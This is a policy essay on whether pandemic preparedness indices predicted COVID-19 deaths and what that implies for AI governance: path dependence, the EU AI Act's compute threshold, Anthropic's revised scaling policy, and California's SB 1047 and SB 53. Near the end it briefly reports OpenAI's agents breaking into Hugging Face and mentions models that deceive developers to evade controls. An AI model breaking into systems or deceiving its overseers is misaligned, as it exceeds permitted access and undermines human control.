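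The scores did poorly in the first tests. *The Global Health Security index and Joint External Evaluation score for health* (Haider, Yavlinsky and colleagues, 2020) compared them with how fast countries found their first Covid-19 case and with deaths per million up to 1 July 2020. How fast countries found their first case depended mainly on how many infected travellers were likely to arrive from China. Countries with higher scores tended to have more deaths, with a correlation of 0.31 on a scale from −1 to 1. Once Haider and colleagues accounted for other differences between countries, the scores no longer predicted deaths, but each extra percentage point in the share of people over 65 went with about 10% more deaths.

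Part of the explanation is that well-prepared countries are better at testing for a new virus and recording causes of death, so they can report more COVID-19 deaths than other countries even if fewer of their people die. *Pandemic preparedness improves national-level SARS-CoV-2 infection and mortality data completeness* cites estimates that health authorities detected only 7% of infections worldwide and that the true number of deaths was at least three times the reported number. High scorers also tend to be rich countries with old populations, and the virus reached many of them early. Markovic, Salom and colleagues (2022), in *Analyzing the GHSI puzzle of whether highly developed countries fared worse*, attribute most of the odd result to these causes.

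In Europe, the correlation between preparedness scores and death rates reversed over time for the same countries. Goldschmidt (2022), in *The Global Health Security Index*, followed the larger EU countries and the United Kingdom. Early in the pandemic the correlation was 0.52, so countries with higher scores tended to have higher death rates. It had disappeared by the end of 2020, and by July 2021 it was −0.55. An analyst who judged the index in the summer of 2020 would have reached the opposite conclusion from one who judged it a year later.

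The best-known attempt to correct for both age and missing deaths covers 183 countries in 2020 and 2021. Ledesma, Isaac and colleagues (2023), in *Evaluation of the Global Health Security Index as a predictor of COVID-19*, started from excess deaths, meaning deaths above the number expected in normal years, as estimated by the Institute for Health Metrics and Evaluation (IHME). They divided these by the deaths a country would have had if each of its age groups had died of COVID-19 at the American rate:

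Mortality ratio = excess deaths / Σ (US COVID-19 death rate in each age group × the country's population in that group)

Suppose a country had 30,000 excess deaths, and American death rates would have produced 20,000 in a population of its size and age. Its ratio is 1.5, so it did worse than the United States even after allowing for age.

The correlation between scores and excess death rates was still slightly positive, at 0.11, but fell to −0.39 after the adjustment for age. When Ledesma and colleagues also controlled for national income, a score five points higher was associated with a mortality ratio 0.21 lower (95% confidence interval 0.06 to 0.37). That is about 12% of the world average ratio of 1.79.

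The finding depends heavily on which estimate of excess deaths is used. When Ledesma and colleagues repeated the analysis with estimates from the World Health Organization and *The Economist*, the relation disappeared. They object that those estimates rely more on the deaths that countries reported. But where records are poor, IHME infers deaths partly from other facts about a country, and if those facts are related to preparedness, its model could itself create some of the relation. NTI also had a stake in the result, since it publishes the index, and its *New study shows robust pandemic preparedness strongly linked to lower COVID-19 mortality* names NTI researchers among those who led the analysis.

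A second large study used IHME estimates and made similar corrections, yet found no benefit from preparedness. *Pandemic preparedness and COVID-19* (Bollyky, Hulland and colleagues, 2022) covered 177 countries up to September 2021. It analysed the share of people who caught the virus separately from the share of infected people who died, and adjusted for many more background conditions, including income, smoking, body weight and air pollution. None of 12 preparedness measures had a meaningful association with either outcome, but trust did. The study calculated that if people everywhere had trusted each other at least as much as Danes do, the world might have had 40% fewer infections, assuming that trust was the cause.

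Islands account for some of the disagreement. In a 2025 study, summarised in their briefing *The Global Health Security Index*, the public health researchers Boyd, Baker and Wilson analysed 47 islands separately from 142 other places, using pre-pandemic scores. Outside the islands, better-prepared places had fewer deaths, even after the researchers controlled for income and corruption. A place with 100 excess deaths per 100,000 people could expect about 27 fewer if it scored ten points higher. On the islands, the score made no difference. The islands averaged 59 excess deaths per 100,000, against 193 elsewhere, apparently because many of them could close their borders, which counted for little in the index.

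In the most recent study, *Structural gradients in excess mortality during and after the COVID-19 pandemic*, Jang, Choi and colleagues (2026) followed 59 countries with complete monthly death records. Countries that scored higher on the index had fewer excess deaths in 2020 and 2021, but the relation was weaker among rich countries alone and among emerging economies alone. They concluded that the index mostly reflects how developed a country is. Splitting 59 countries into two groups also makes a modest effect hard to detect, so their result does not show that preparation is useless.

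The early finding that prepared countries did worse was almost certainly an artefact of inaccurate death counts and differences in population age. Preparedness is more likely to have had a modest protective effect than none, but nobody has cleanly separated that effect from the benefits of being rich and well governed. *Does it matter that standard preparedness indices did not predict COVID-19 outcomes?*, a commentary on the dispute, argues that an index can measure real capacities even when it fails to predict deaths.

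### What the pandemic evidence implies for AI

The studies that favour the index agree that its "risk environment" category mattered most. This category covers how well a government works, how much people trust it and how unequal the country is. In Ledesma and colleagues' data, a score five points higher in this category was associated with a mortality ratio 0.30 lower, the largest difference for any category. The evidence for practising response plans was weaker. Countries that did so seemed to do somewhat better, but the interval ranged from a substantial benefit to a small harm. For AI, this suggests that a testing institute will do more good inside a government that can act on its findings, and that routines practised on small cases are worth having but unproven.

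A country can have the capacity and fail to use it, as the United States did. It led the ranking, yet 40 of the 57 high-income countries in the study had lower mortality ratios. Ledesma and colleagues blame policies that differed between states, early rules that delayed diagnostic testing, and mixed messages to the public. An AI institute could fail in the same way if its testers identified a dangerous model in time but ministries were still arguing about which of them had the power to act.

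Experts who prepare early may also neglect the measure that matters most. Those who designed the index in 2019 knew a great deal about epidemics but gave little weight to the measure that seems to have saved the most lives on islands. AI institutes have concentrated on measuring what models can do. If the next emergency depends on something else, such as how fast a government can shut down agents already running on thousands of computers, excellent test results will help less than the institutes' founders hoped.

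None of the numbers can be applied to AI institutes, because the index describes whole health systems that countries built over many decades, while an AI institute is one office with a few hundred people at most. Epidemics had also happened many times before 2020, so health officials knew roughly what to prepare for.

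## Rules and plans that outlast their assumptions

People who write rules for a new technology can't study past cases the way health officials preparing for a pandemic can study centuries of earlier ones, because most of the technology's effects appear only after many people have started using it. In *The Social Control of Technology* (1980), the British historian of science David Collingridge argued that a government can avoid a technology's harmful effects only if it knows about them while it can still change the technology, and that this seldom happens. Change is easy early on, when nobody knows what needs changing, but by the time the harm is obvious, the technology is often "part of the whole economics and social fabric" (quoted in *The pacing problem, the Collingridge dilemma, technological determinism*, 2018).

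In 1900 a government could have kept cars out of city centres with little protest, but hardly anyone foresaw smog or suburbs without shops. By 1960 the harm was obvious, but millions of people lived in places they could reach only by car. *Social Control of Technological Risks*, a law review article, explains that a technology's effects are hard to know early because it is still changing, and they show only as companies turn it into products, sell them widely and build other things around them.

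People often propose writing a rule early, while the industry is small, and correcting it once they know more. This works only if the rule is easier to change than the technology. Collingridge advised decision-makers to prefer choices whose mistakes they could detect quickly and correct easily, but mistakes in many laws take a long time to detect and are hard to correct.

### Why policies are hard to reverse

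Path dependence is the tendency of an early choice to become harder to reverse as people and organisations adapt to it. Pierson (2000), in *Increasing Returns, Path Dependence, and the Study of Politics*, illustrates it with an urn that contains one red ball and one black ball. Someone draws a ball at random, puts it back with another of the same colour, and repeats this until the urn is full. If the first ball is red, the share of red balls rises from 50% to 67%, which makes red more likely on the next draw. Once the urn holds 500 balls of each colour, adding a red one raises the red share by only 0.05 percentage points. The final mix could be almost anything, and luck in the first few draws largely determines it.

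Pierson takes four causes of this pattern from the economist Brian Arthur, who studied why some technologies beat better ones. They apply to rules as well. Suppose a country makes AI companies file a safety report in a fixed format for every model above a certain size:

- Set-up costs: The regulator builds a database and the companies hire staff to write the reports. They would have to pay again for a different system.
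- Learning: After three years both sides can write and read the reports quickly, so any alternative looks slow and unreliable.
- Coordination: Auditors, insurers and other countries adopt the format, because a company that sells in ten countries wants to fill in one form.
- Expectations: Companies that expect the format to become standard prepare for it, which helps to make it standard.

None of this depends on whether the reports tell anyone how dangerous a model is.

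Pierson argues that bad choices are even harder to correct in politics than in markets. A company with a bad product loses customers to a better one, but citizens can't switch to a rival regulator. It is also hard to tell whether a policy works, especially one meant to prevent a disaster. Politicians often leave office before a reform pays off, and most legislatures give opponents several chances to block one. Those who gain from a rule can also use their position to protect it. A large AI company that has already paid to comply may come to defend a law it once fought, because new competitors would have to pay too.

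Pierson discusses an objection by the economists Stan Liebowitz and Stephen Margolis, who argue that if people chose as well as they could with what they knew, it makes little sense to call the result inefficient just because something else would have turned out better. Similarly, people drafting AI policy in 2021 could not have known how AI would develop by 2026, so an outdated rule doesn't prove that they were careless. It is fairer to ask whether they made the rule easy to correct, since they did know that their forecasts were poor.

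Not every early policy becomes entrenched. President Trump could revoke Biden's executive order on AI without a vote in Congress, and companies had less than 15 months to adapt to it before he did. Pierson's theory explains why policies persist once people have built things around them, but his urn example also shows how hard it is to predict which policies will persist.

### The British plan for influenza

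A plan can misdirect a government even if no law requires anyone to follow it. When COVID-19 arrived, Britain's only national pandemic strategy was the influenza strategy that the Department of Health had published in 2011. *Module 1* (Hallett, 2024), the first report of the UK's public inquiry into the pandemic, examined how that strategy had shaped the country's preparations.

Officials worked from two scenarios. In the 2019 risk assessment, their reasonable worst case was 820,000 deaths from pandemic influenza, but only 200 from any other new infectious disease. The smaller scenario was based on the SARS outbreak of 2002–2003. The expert committee that advised on it had called another such outbreak probable, but warned that it could not estimate the likelihood or impact any further. The department still planned for an outbreak the size of SARS.

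Nobody prepared for mass testing, because an outbreak that kills 200 people doesn't require it. Staff in the health service's programme for rare and dangerous infections routinely tested patients, traced their contacts and isolated them, but only in small numbers. A separate group of officials planned for pandemics. Hallett says the government never adequately explained why it kept the two apart.

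The strategy also assumed that nobody could stop a new influenza virus from spreading through the country. It therefore told local services to prepare for 210,000 to 315,000 extra deaths in as little as 15 weeks, and it said little about how to prevent them. Matt Hancock, who had been health secretary for 18 months when the pandemic began, told the inquiry that this was a much bigger mistake than preparing for the wrong virus. He may be right, but he was responsible for the strategy during those months and did not change it.

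Nobody else had changed the strategy either. Officials recorded in November 2018, and again a year later, that it needed a "refresh", though they had only minor edits in mind. Jeremy Hunt, who was health secretary from 2012 to 2018, could not recall anyone advising him to update it. According to repeated risk assessments between 2008 and 2019, the department had a national plan for SARS. Hallett asked for the plan but never received one, and doubts that it existed.

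In early 2020 ministers dropped the strategy and improvised. Mark Woolhouse, an epidemiologist, told the inquiry that the government had no guidelines for when to impose a lockdown and no clear idea of what one would achieve.

The officials had reasons for what they did. Experts across the Western world considered influenza the greatest pandemic threat, and Hallett agrees that it still is. Katharine Hammond, who ran the government's emergency-planning secretariat, said she did not have enough staff to plan for several kinds of pandemic. Patrick Vallance, the chief scientific adviser, did not think it was possible to prepare a detailed response to every possible disease. He recommended building general abilities useful in many emergencies, and putting an expiry date on important plans so that somebody has to reconsider them.

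Some of the influenza work did help. Hallett commends the strategy's aims, which included weighing the harm from a disease against the harm from the response. A better example is a pandemic influenza bill that civil servants drafted after a 2016 exercise. They used it as the basis for the Coronavirus Act, which Parliament passed within a week in March 2020. Starting from the draft saved time, although the government imposed the lockdown in England under a 1984 law. As with the US Treasury's work in 2008, the legal drafting was still useful after the forecast had failed.

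The stockpile of protective equipment was much less useful. According to the UK Covid-19 Inquiry's *Module 5 Report*, it was in a "perilous condition" when the pandemic began, short of vital items and full of expired ones. Poor maintenance was more to blame than poor foresight, since gloves and masks protect against many diseases.

Hallett can more easily show what officials failed to build than how many lives it would have saved. But the government has accepted her main criticism. In *£1 billion invested in health protection as new Pandemic Strategy published*, the Department of Health and Social Care promises a draft "All Pandemic Hazards Bill", which ministers could introduce against a range of pathogens.

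### The EU AI Act

Ministers could abandon the influenza strategy quickly because it was only a plan. The European Union's AI Act is a law, and changing it takes the agreement of the European Parliament and most member governments.

The European Commission proposed the AI Act in April 2021. The proposal classified AI systems by use. It would ban a few uses, such as social scoring by governments, and impose strict duties on "high-risk" ones, such as screening job applicants or deciding who gets a loan. It had no rules for general-purpose models, which can write code, answer medical questions and summarise contracts, and so have no single use to classify.

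Member governments began to discuss general-purpose AI in late 2021, but the issue became urgent only after OpenAI released ChatGPT in November 2022. In June 2023 the Parliament voted to add duties for companies that make such models. That November, France, Germany and Italy tried to replace these duties with codes of conduct. Negotiators agreed on a compromise in December, and the Act entered into force in August 2024.

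Under the compromise, every company that offers a general-purpose model must document it and publish a summary of its training data. Companies whose models pose a "systemic risk" must also test them for serious dangers, reduce those dangers, report serious incidents and protect the models from theft. The Act presumes that a model poses a systemic risk if its training used more than 10^25 floating-point operations (FLOP), the basic calculations of a computer.

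The early draft of the Act was wrong about the technology, but it still helped the EU. It was already before the Parliament when ChatGPT appeared, so supporters of rules for general-purpose models could add a chapter to it. Without the draft, the Commission would have had to start from nothing in 2023, and companies and governments might have lost interest in binding rules before the Commission finished.

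The Act took effect in stages. The duties for general-purpose models began in August 2025, but the Commission could not enforce them with fines until 2 August 2026. It can now fine a company up to 3% of its worldwide annual turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher.

Most of the EU AI Act's duties for high-risk systems were due to begin on 2 August 2026, but the European standards bodies had not finished the technical standards that would tell companies how to comply. In November 2025 the Commission proposed postponing the duties in a package of amendments called the Digital Omnibus. The National Law Review's *EU Digital Omnibus on AI Enters Into Force* (2026) dates the final version to 27 July 2026, six days before the old deadline. The duties now start on 2 December 2027 for some high-risk systems and on 2 August 2028 for others. The same law bans using AI to make child sexual abuse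 material or intimate images of people without their consent.

The EU postponed rules it had first drafted in 2021, while the chapter that negotiators had added in a hurry took effect. The postponement had more to do with slow standards bodies than with outdated assumptions about AI. It still shows that legislators can change even a complicated law when companies and governments both want it, although they took eight months and kept the old classification by use.

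The delay also put companies that had prepared for August 2026 at a disadvantage, because they had spent money earlier than they needed to, while companies that had bet on a delay saved it. More companies may bet on a delay before the next deadline. The expectations Pierson describes can thus weaken a rule as well as entrench it, because companies have little reason to adapt to a law they expect to be postponed.

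### What a compute threshold misses

Regulators like to measure training compute because a company can estimate it before training starts, and because it used to be a fair guide to what a model could do. It has become a worse guide as models have gained more from computation done when they are used, such as writing out a long chain of reasoning before answering, or trying a problem many times and keeping the best attempt.

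A rough calculation shows how much the threshold can miss. Training a model takes about six operations for each parameter (an adjustable number inside the model) and each token (a word or piece of a word) of training text. A model with 100 billion parameters and 15 trillion tokens of training text therefore needs:

6 × 10^11 × (1.5 × 10^13) = 9 × 10^24 FLOP

This is just below the EU's threshold. The model performs about two operations per parameter for each token it generates, so a direct answer of 500 tokens takes about 10^14 FLOP. If the model makes 100 attempts at a hard problem and generates 50,000 tokens of reasoning each time, it uses about 10^18 FLOP, or 10,000 times as much. None of this computation counts towards the threshold, because the Act counts only computation that improves the model before its release.

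Suppose, for illustration, that using 100 times as much computation to answer helps as much as training with ten times as much. The user's 10,000-fold increase would then be worth a 100-fold increase in training, and the model would perform like one trained with 9 × 10^26 FLOP. A model trained with 2 × 10^25 FLOP that answered directly would be much weaker, but it would be the only one of the two above the threshold. The actual benefit depends on the task, and on some tasks extra attempts hardly help, especially if nobody can tell which attempt is right.

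Better training methods cause a similar problem. If they cut the computation needed for a given ability by two-thirds each year, then two years later a company could match a 10^25 FLOP model with about 10^24 FLOP.

Despite these problems, a regulator can still use the threshold to decide which companies to question first, because the most capable models will probably stay above it. The Act also lets the Commission classify a model below the threshold as a systemic risk on other evidence, such as test results or number of users, and lets a company argue that a model above it is not dangerous. The threshold does more harm if officials treat any model below it as safe.

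### Rules designed to change

The drafters of the AI Act expected the threshold to become outdated, so they let the Commission amend it through a delegated act. Such an act takes effect unless the Parliament or the member governments object within three months, and either can extend that period by another three months.

McCray, Oye and Petersen (2010), in *Planned adaptation in risk regulation*, surveyed how often the US government uses planned adaptation, in which a government commits in advance to reconsider a policy and gathers new evidence for that purpose. They collected 32 initiatives that supposedly involved revising old rules, mostly in health, safety and the environment, and found that only five met this definition.

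Five in 32 is 16%, but the share among all US programmes must be far lower, because McCray and colleagues had asked officials and lawyers for the most promising examples. In six of the rejected cases, an agency had promised to review its rules every two, three or five years, but McCray and colleagues could not confirm that any of these reviews had happened. Other agencies changed rules without collecting evidence, or collected it without changing anything. Highway safety officials, for example, studied the effects of old rules but knew of no study that had led to a new one. McCray and colleagues call their survey preliminary, and it covered only one country, but the result is discouraging for anyone who relies on a promise to review a law later.

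The best example they found concerns air pollution. In 1977 Congress told the Environmental Protection Agency (EPA) to review the science behind its national air-quality standards every five years. EPA scientists summarise the evidence on a pollutant, outside experts check the summary, and other officials then decide whether to change the standard. The agency has often missed its deadlines and started several reviews only after a court order. Even so, it had revised its standard for airborne particles three times by 2010. It began by limiting the total amount of particles. When studies showed that small ones do the most harm, it limited those under 10 micrometres across, and later those under 2.5.

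These revisions matter because controlling particles accounts for about two-thirds of the benefits of all US regulation, according to estimates that McCray and colleagues cite. The EPA changed what it measured as well as how much it allowed. If training compute becomes a poor guide to danger, the Commission will likewise need to change what it measures, because raising the threshold from 10^25 to 10^26 would not be enough. The Act lets the Commission add other indicators, but new duties for companies that run AI agents, for example, would probably need new legislation.

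Review dates also encourage research, because few people will pay to study a question that a government has permanently settled. Knowing that the EPA would reconsider the particle standard, Congress funded a ten-year research programme aimed at the coming reviews. A fixed date for reviewing the compute threshold would give researchers a similar reason to develop a better alternative.

But five years between reviews is far too long for AI. At the rates METR has measured, the length of tasks that AI agents can finish would double between nine and 17 times before the next review. A review triggered by an event can happen sooner than a scheduled one. The US National Transportation Safety Board keeps teams ready to investigate any civil aviation accident and then recommends changes. Authorities have adopted more than 80% of its recommendations across all forms of transport. An AI accident board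 could work the same way, although it would learn about a danger only after an accident or a near miss.

McCray and colleagues also asked why planned adaptation is so rare. Regulators worry that companies won't obey a rule that might soon change, and that revising it will make them look weak. They have little money to review old decisions. Companies often prefer a bad rule to an unpredictable one, while public-interest groups may fear having to argue the same case again against richer opponents. Agencies seldom volunteer to review their rules, so the legislature usually has to require it.

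A sunset clause puts more pressure on legislators, because the law expires unless they renew it, but they may renew it without much thought. The USA PATRIOT Act of 2001 had 16 surveillance provisions due to expire at the end of 2005, and Congress made 14 of them permanent in March 2006. A useful law can also lapse by accident. In July 2023 Congress failed to renew a programme that protected chemical plants against terrorism, and the government lost its power to inspect them. A sunset clause suits emergency powers, which should end when the emergency does. It is riskier for AI safety rules, since a well-funded industry could end them just by delaying the vote.

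Governments can also start by requiring information and decide on prohibitions later, as several US states have done with AI. This addresses the early side of Collingridge's dilemma, because officials learn about the technology before they commit. *Lessons of the Past* (Oye, 2016) describes a related approach to medicines called adaptive licensing. The regulator conditionally approves a drug earlier than usual, tracks patients through registries and health records, and then revises the licence.

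Reports are useful only if people have a reason to file them and somebody reads them. American doctors were supposed to report side effects to the drug regulator, but McCray and colleagues point out that a busy doctor had to suspect the drug, question his own choice of treatment and take the trouble to write a report. An AI company would have to suspect its own product, and might be sued over what it reported. A regulator therefore needs penalties for not reporting and some way to check, such as its own tests.

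The last remedy ties a duty to what a model can do. A rule might require strong security once a model can help a novice make a dangerous virus, regardless of how much computation was used to train it. Drafters don't have to predict when a model will reach that point, and if AI progresses slowly, the duty may not apply for many years. But someone has to measure the ability, which can be very hard. The 2025 laboratory trial with novices, for example, left too much uncertainty to tell whether AI had doubled their success rate, so nobody could have said whether a rule with that threshold applied. Drafters would have to decide in advance whether the duty applies when the evidence is unclear.

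### Anthropic's revised commitments

AI companies have tried capability triggers more than governments have. In September 2023 Anthropic published its first Responsible Scaling Policy, a set of commitments for managing its models' risks. The policy defined levels of safeguards, based on the biosafety levels of laboratories that handle dangerous organisms, and required stricter ones as models became more capable. Anthropic promised to pause if a model's abilities outpaced the safeguards.

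Anthropic's policy did affect at least one release. In May 2025 the company launched Claude Opus 4 with stricter protections against biological misuse because it could not rule out that the model had reached the relevant threshold. But these protections were much less burdensome than stopping development would have been.

In February 2026 Anthropic rewrote the policy. The new version relies on published plans for safety work and regular reports on risk, and it drops the promise to pause whenever safeguards are inadequate. Semafor reported in *Anthropic eases AI safety restrictions to avoid slowing development* (2026) that the company would no longer pause if it lacked a significant lead over a competitor.

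A serious argument for the change is that if one cautious company stops while its rivals continue, the less cautious ones will set the pace, and the company that stopped will have less money for safety research and less influence over regulation. The 2023 promise made more sense if other companies would make similar ones or governments would require them. When neither happened, Anthropic updated a rule whose assumptions had failed, as critics wish British officials had done with their influenza strategy.

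A promise to pause matters most when pausing would put the company at a disadvantage. A company far ahead of its competitors can stop for six months at little risk, so it hardly needs a promise. Outsiders wanted the commitment for when rivals were close and the company would be tempted to continue, and Anthropic removed it for that case. Anyone who had relied on the promise, such as an official who thought it made a law less urgent, had relied on something Anthropic could withdraw without outside approval.

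Outsiders also can't easily tell an honest change of mind from an opportunistic one. In Sobel's model of credibility, an enemy keeps his word while the stakes are low and breaks it when they are high. A sincere company may do the same if it learns that its promise was unwise. Its published reasons help a little, but saying in 2023 what would lead it to drop the promise would have helped more.

The EU needed a public vote and eight months to postpone its high-risk duties, but Anthropic's board could approve the new policy by itself. A government or company could take a middle course by making a commitment easier to tighten than to loosen. For instance, a company might be free to strengthen its safeguards at once but have to give six months' notice, or get an outside body's consent, before weakening them.

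It would also help to separate the people who judge the evidence from those who decide what to do about it, as all five of the successful American programmes did. The National Transportation Safety Board became fully independent in 1975, after cargo doors failed in flight on DC-10s and critics accused the manufacturer, the aviation regulator and the White House of resisting the board's advice. Similarly, outside testers could decide whether a model has reached a threshold, so that a company under pressure could not avoid its commitment by reinterpreting the results.

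Such limits would leave the company stuck with a rule that no longer made sense if the outside body refused its consent for bad reasons, or if a competitor released a dangerous model during the notice period. But a six-month notice period is short compared with the eight years that British officials left their influenza strategy unchanged, and it would give governments time to pass a law before the weaker policy took effect.

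## How early campaigns change later politics

A campaign can make later policy harder to pass even if it never produces a binding rule. Companies that organised against one bill are ready to oppose the next. If only one party supported the bill, the other may come to see the whole subject as its opponents' cause. Legislators who took a risk by supporting it may not do so again if they got angry phone calls and the bill failed.

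Leicht thinks AI safety advocates did this kind of damage in the two years after ChatGPT came out. In his 2024 essay, he praised the testing institutes but mainly criticized the campaigns for binding rules. He concedes that the campaigns made more people aware of the risks. But he expects AI to cause medium-sized harms before very large ones, and the smaller harms would have drawn attention to the subject anyway. He doubts that the campaigns made a comprehensive safety law more likely to pass by 2028.

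### Costs first, benefits later

When a law against future dangers takes effect, companies immediately have to write reports and hire compliance staff, and critics can point to every start-up that complains. The benefit is a disaster that doesn't happen, perhaps years later, so hardly anyone's life gets noticeably better in the meantime. As a result, many more people have a reason to attack the law than to defend it. Advocates also need to warn of the danger to justify the law, and they can lose trust if the danger is slow to appear.

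Leicht's other main complaint is about safety advocates' allies. In Europe, the advocates cared mostly about the AI Act's chapter on general-purpose models. When the whole Act was at risk of failing, they joined a broad coalition to save it and became associated with parts of the law that industry and right-wing parties disliked. In California, the actors' union SAG-AFTRA endorsed the AI safety bill SB 1047. *What Comes After SB 1047?*, a critic's essay, claims that some of the actors who joined the campaign dismissed the risk of catastrophe and simply disliked AI. Allies like these bring publicity, but they let opponents describe safety as an excuse for slowing AI down.

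Working with industry can also alienate other groups. When advocates supported testing requirements that the leading developers also favoured, civil-society groups suspected them of helping those companies capture the regulators. Advocates would have offended somebody by working with almost any ally who could help pass a bill.

Leicht expects the opposition to outlast the bills that provoked it. Academics and smaller companies that favour open models kept fighting SB 1047 after its sponsors had made substantial concessions. He thinks they will be more effective next time, because they already know each other and know which attacks worked.

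Opponents' writing from 2024 supports part of this. Reason's *California Lawmakers Face Backlash Over Doomsday-Driven AI Bill* claims that industry and mainstream academics had little reason to approach legislators before SB 1047. *California's AI bill was an avoidable disaster*, from an investment firm's publication, Air Street Press, complains that AI safety campaigners had repeatedly outclassed its own side and urges readers to learn from their methods. Both pieces were written to rally opponents, so they may exaggerate how unprepared those opponents had been. Companies would also probably have organised against the first serious attempt at binding rules whenever it came, so an earlier campaign may only have changed when they did so.

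Leicht would rather have used the first policy window to strengthen the testing institutes, but he makes an exception for people who believed it was their only chance. He writes that they should have pushed even harder, because the measures they won were too weak and too easy to undo. He also assumes that AI will become dangerous fairly smoothly, with visible warnings, and admits that his argument is less persuasive if it doesn't. His advice therefore depends on a forecast that another window will open in time.

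### SB 1047

Scott Wiener, a Democratic state senator from San Francisco, introduced SB 1047 in February 2024. The final text, California Legislature's *Senate Bill No. 1047* (2024), covered models that took more than 10^26 operations and $100 million to train. Before training one, a developer would have had to write a safety plan, protect the model from theft and make sure it could shut the model down. The bill would also have barred developers from releasing a model that posed an unreasonable risk of causing or enabling a "critical harm", such as mass casualties from a biological weapon or $500 million of damage from a cyberattack on critical infrastructure.

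The bill also contained a plan for CalCompute, a public computing cluster for researchers and start-ups. According to *SB 1047 Our Side of the Story*, a supporter's humorous account, the idea came from a progressive nonprofit that wanted more people to share the benefits of AI, and somebody combined its proposals with those of the safety advocates.

Positions on the bill did not follow party lines. Elon Musk supported it, while Nancy Pelosi, a Democratic congresswoman from San Francisco, criticised it (JURIST, *California governor vetoes AI regulation bill for over-breadth*, 2024). Geoffrey Hinton and Yoshua Bengio, two of the most cited AI researchers, also supported it. OpenAI was among the Silicon Valley opponents (Gluck, *California Gov. Gavin Newsom Vetoes High-Profile AI Bill*, 2024), and *California's governor vetoes controversial AI safety bill* (Brice, 2024) describes an intense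 lobbying campaign by the industry.

*A Heated California Debate Offers Lessons for AI Safety Governance* (Kohler and Klaus, 2024) describes the dispute over a California AI safety bill. Opponents called the dangers fantasies and said the bill would hurt companies that build on freely available models. Supporters replied that most leading developers had already promised to do the required testing, and that American law already requires companies to take reasonable care that their products don't hurt people. Kohler and Klaus think the sponsors were partly to blame for the opposition, because the first version exposed developers to perjury charges and used unfamiliar legal language that seemed to endanger open models.

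Wiener removed or softened many such provisions over the summer, but opposition in the Senate grew. The Senate first passed the bill 32–1, according to California Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection's *SB 1047* (2024). The final votes were 30–9 in the Senate and 48–16 in the Assembly, according to the encyclopedia article *Safe and Secure Innovation for Frontier Artificial Intelligence Models Act*. This fits Leicht's claim that concessions did little to reduce opposition, although senators may also have taken the final vote more seriously than the first.

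Governor Gavin Newsom vetoed SB 1047 on 29 September 2024. In his *SB 1047 Veto Message* (Newsom, 2024), he objected mainly that the bill singled out the largest and most expensive models. Smaller ones might be just as dangerous, he wrote, so the bill could give the public "a false sense of security". He also objected that it ignored whether a model was used for anything risky. But he agreed that California should not wait for a catastrophe before acting.

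In his office's statement, *Senator Wiener Responds to Governor Newsom Vetoing Landmark AI Bill*, Senator Scott Wiener said he would have liked to hear Newsom's objections while he could still change the bill's text. He also claimed that the debate had "dramatically advanced" AI safety internationally and had forced the big companies to say what protections they could offer. Losing sides often console themselves with such claims, and at the time there was no evidence for these.

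### What survived in SB 53

On the day of the veto, Newsom announced that experts would help the state write better rules (Los Angeles Times, *Gov. Gavin Newsom vetoes AI safety bill opposed by Silicon Valley*, 2024). The group, led by Fei-Fei Li of Stanford, Jennifer Chayes of Berkeley and Mariano-Florentino Cuéllar of the Carnegie Endowment, published its report in June 2025. Wiener used the report to write much of a new bill, SB 53, which Newsom signed exactly a year after the veto.

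The comparison below relies mainly on the California Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection's *SB 53* (2025), an analysis for legislators.

| Subject | SB 1047 (vetoed in 2024) | SB 53 (signed in 2025) |
|---|---|---|
| Companies covered | Developers of models above 10^26 operations and $100 million in training cost | Developers of models above 10^26 operations, with most duties only for those with revenue above $500 million |
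| Safety plan | Write it, follow it and publish an edited copy | The same, but the company chooses its own standards |
| Release of dangerous models | Banned if the risk is unreasonable | No ban |
| Ability to shut models down | Required | Dropped |
| Outside audits | Every year from 2026 | Dropped, but companies must disclose how far they used outside evaluators |
| Reports of serious incidents | Within 72 hours | Within 15 days, or 24 hours if lives are in imminent danger |
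| Protection for whistleblowers | Employees and contractors | Employees who work on serious safety risks |
| Largest fines | 10% of the cost of training computation, then 30% for repeat violations | $1 million per violation |
| Oversight | A new Board of Frontier Models | No new regulator, but a state department suggests updates every year |
| Companies that rent out computing power | Must check customers who could train a covered model | Dropped |
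| CalCompute | Plan for a public cluster | Plan for a public cluster |

SB 53 kept most of SB 1047's disclosure requirements but dropped most of the provisions that would have let the state stop companies. Its fines are also much smaller. For a model that cost $200 million in computation, SB 1047 would have allowed a fine of up to $20 million for a first violation and $60 million for later ones, if the violation had caused harm or an imminent threat to public safety. SB 53's maximum fine is $1 million per violation, which is at most 0.2% of a year's revenue for any company that has to meet all of the law's duties.

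SB 53 also added a requirement that large developers regularly send the state a confidential summary of any catastrophic risks from models they use only inside the company. It added a ban on false or misleading statements about how they manage such risks, and possible fines for companies that break their own published safety plans.

A late change to the definition of an incident could matter. SB 1047 would have required developers to report a model that acted without a user's request if this clearly raised the risk of a critical harm. SB 53 mostly limits reporting to actual harm, such as a death or injury after a company loses control of a model. No one was reported hurt when OpenAI's agents broke into Hugging Face in July 2026. The attack would probably have counted as an incident under SB 1047, but under SB 53 it would have to fit a narrow category for models that deceive their developer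 to get around its controls.

### Did the defeat help?

SB 53 grew out of SB 1047. Wiener wrote both bills, and two of SB 1047's three co-sponsors, Encode and Economic Security California Action, also sponsored SB 53. Economic Security California Action's *Victory! Governor Signs SB 53* (2025) calls the new law the end of a "multi-year campaign". The expert group existed only because Newsom had vetoed SB 1047 and promised to find something better. The phrase "trust but verify" also carried over. Kohler and Klaus, who worked at Carnegie, used it to describe the approach in SB 1047 that they advised future drafters to keep. Cuéllar, Carnegie's president, used it for his group's report, and Anthropic repeated it when it endorsed SB 53. The phrase is common, so it would be weak evidence without the shared employer and sponsors.

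It is harder to tell whether the drafters weakened the bill because they had learned something or because they had to give in. If Wiener had mainly been correcting the faults Newsom named in his veto message, one would expect SB 53 to rely less on the size of models and companies. Instead, Wiener kept the 10^26 threshold and added one based on revenue. The expert group had warned against thresholds based on a company's size, because a small developer can also build a dangerous model. California's Chamber of Commerce and two technology trade groups quoted this warning in their letter on the bill.

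An earlier version of SB 53 would also have required independent audits from 2030 and allowed fines of up to $10 million. The experts had stressed independent evaluation, but Wiener removed both provisions and narrowed the bill in other ways "to address opposition concerns", according to the Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection. Although many of the disclosure rules came from the experts' report, much of what the bill leaves out is therefore the result of bargaining with industry.

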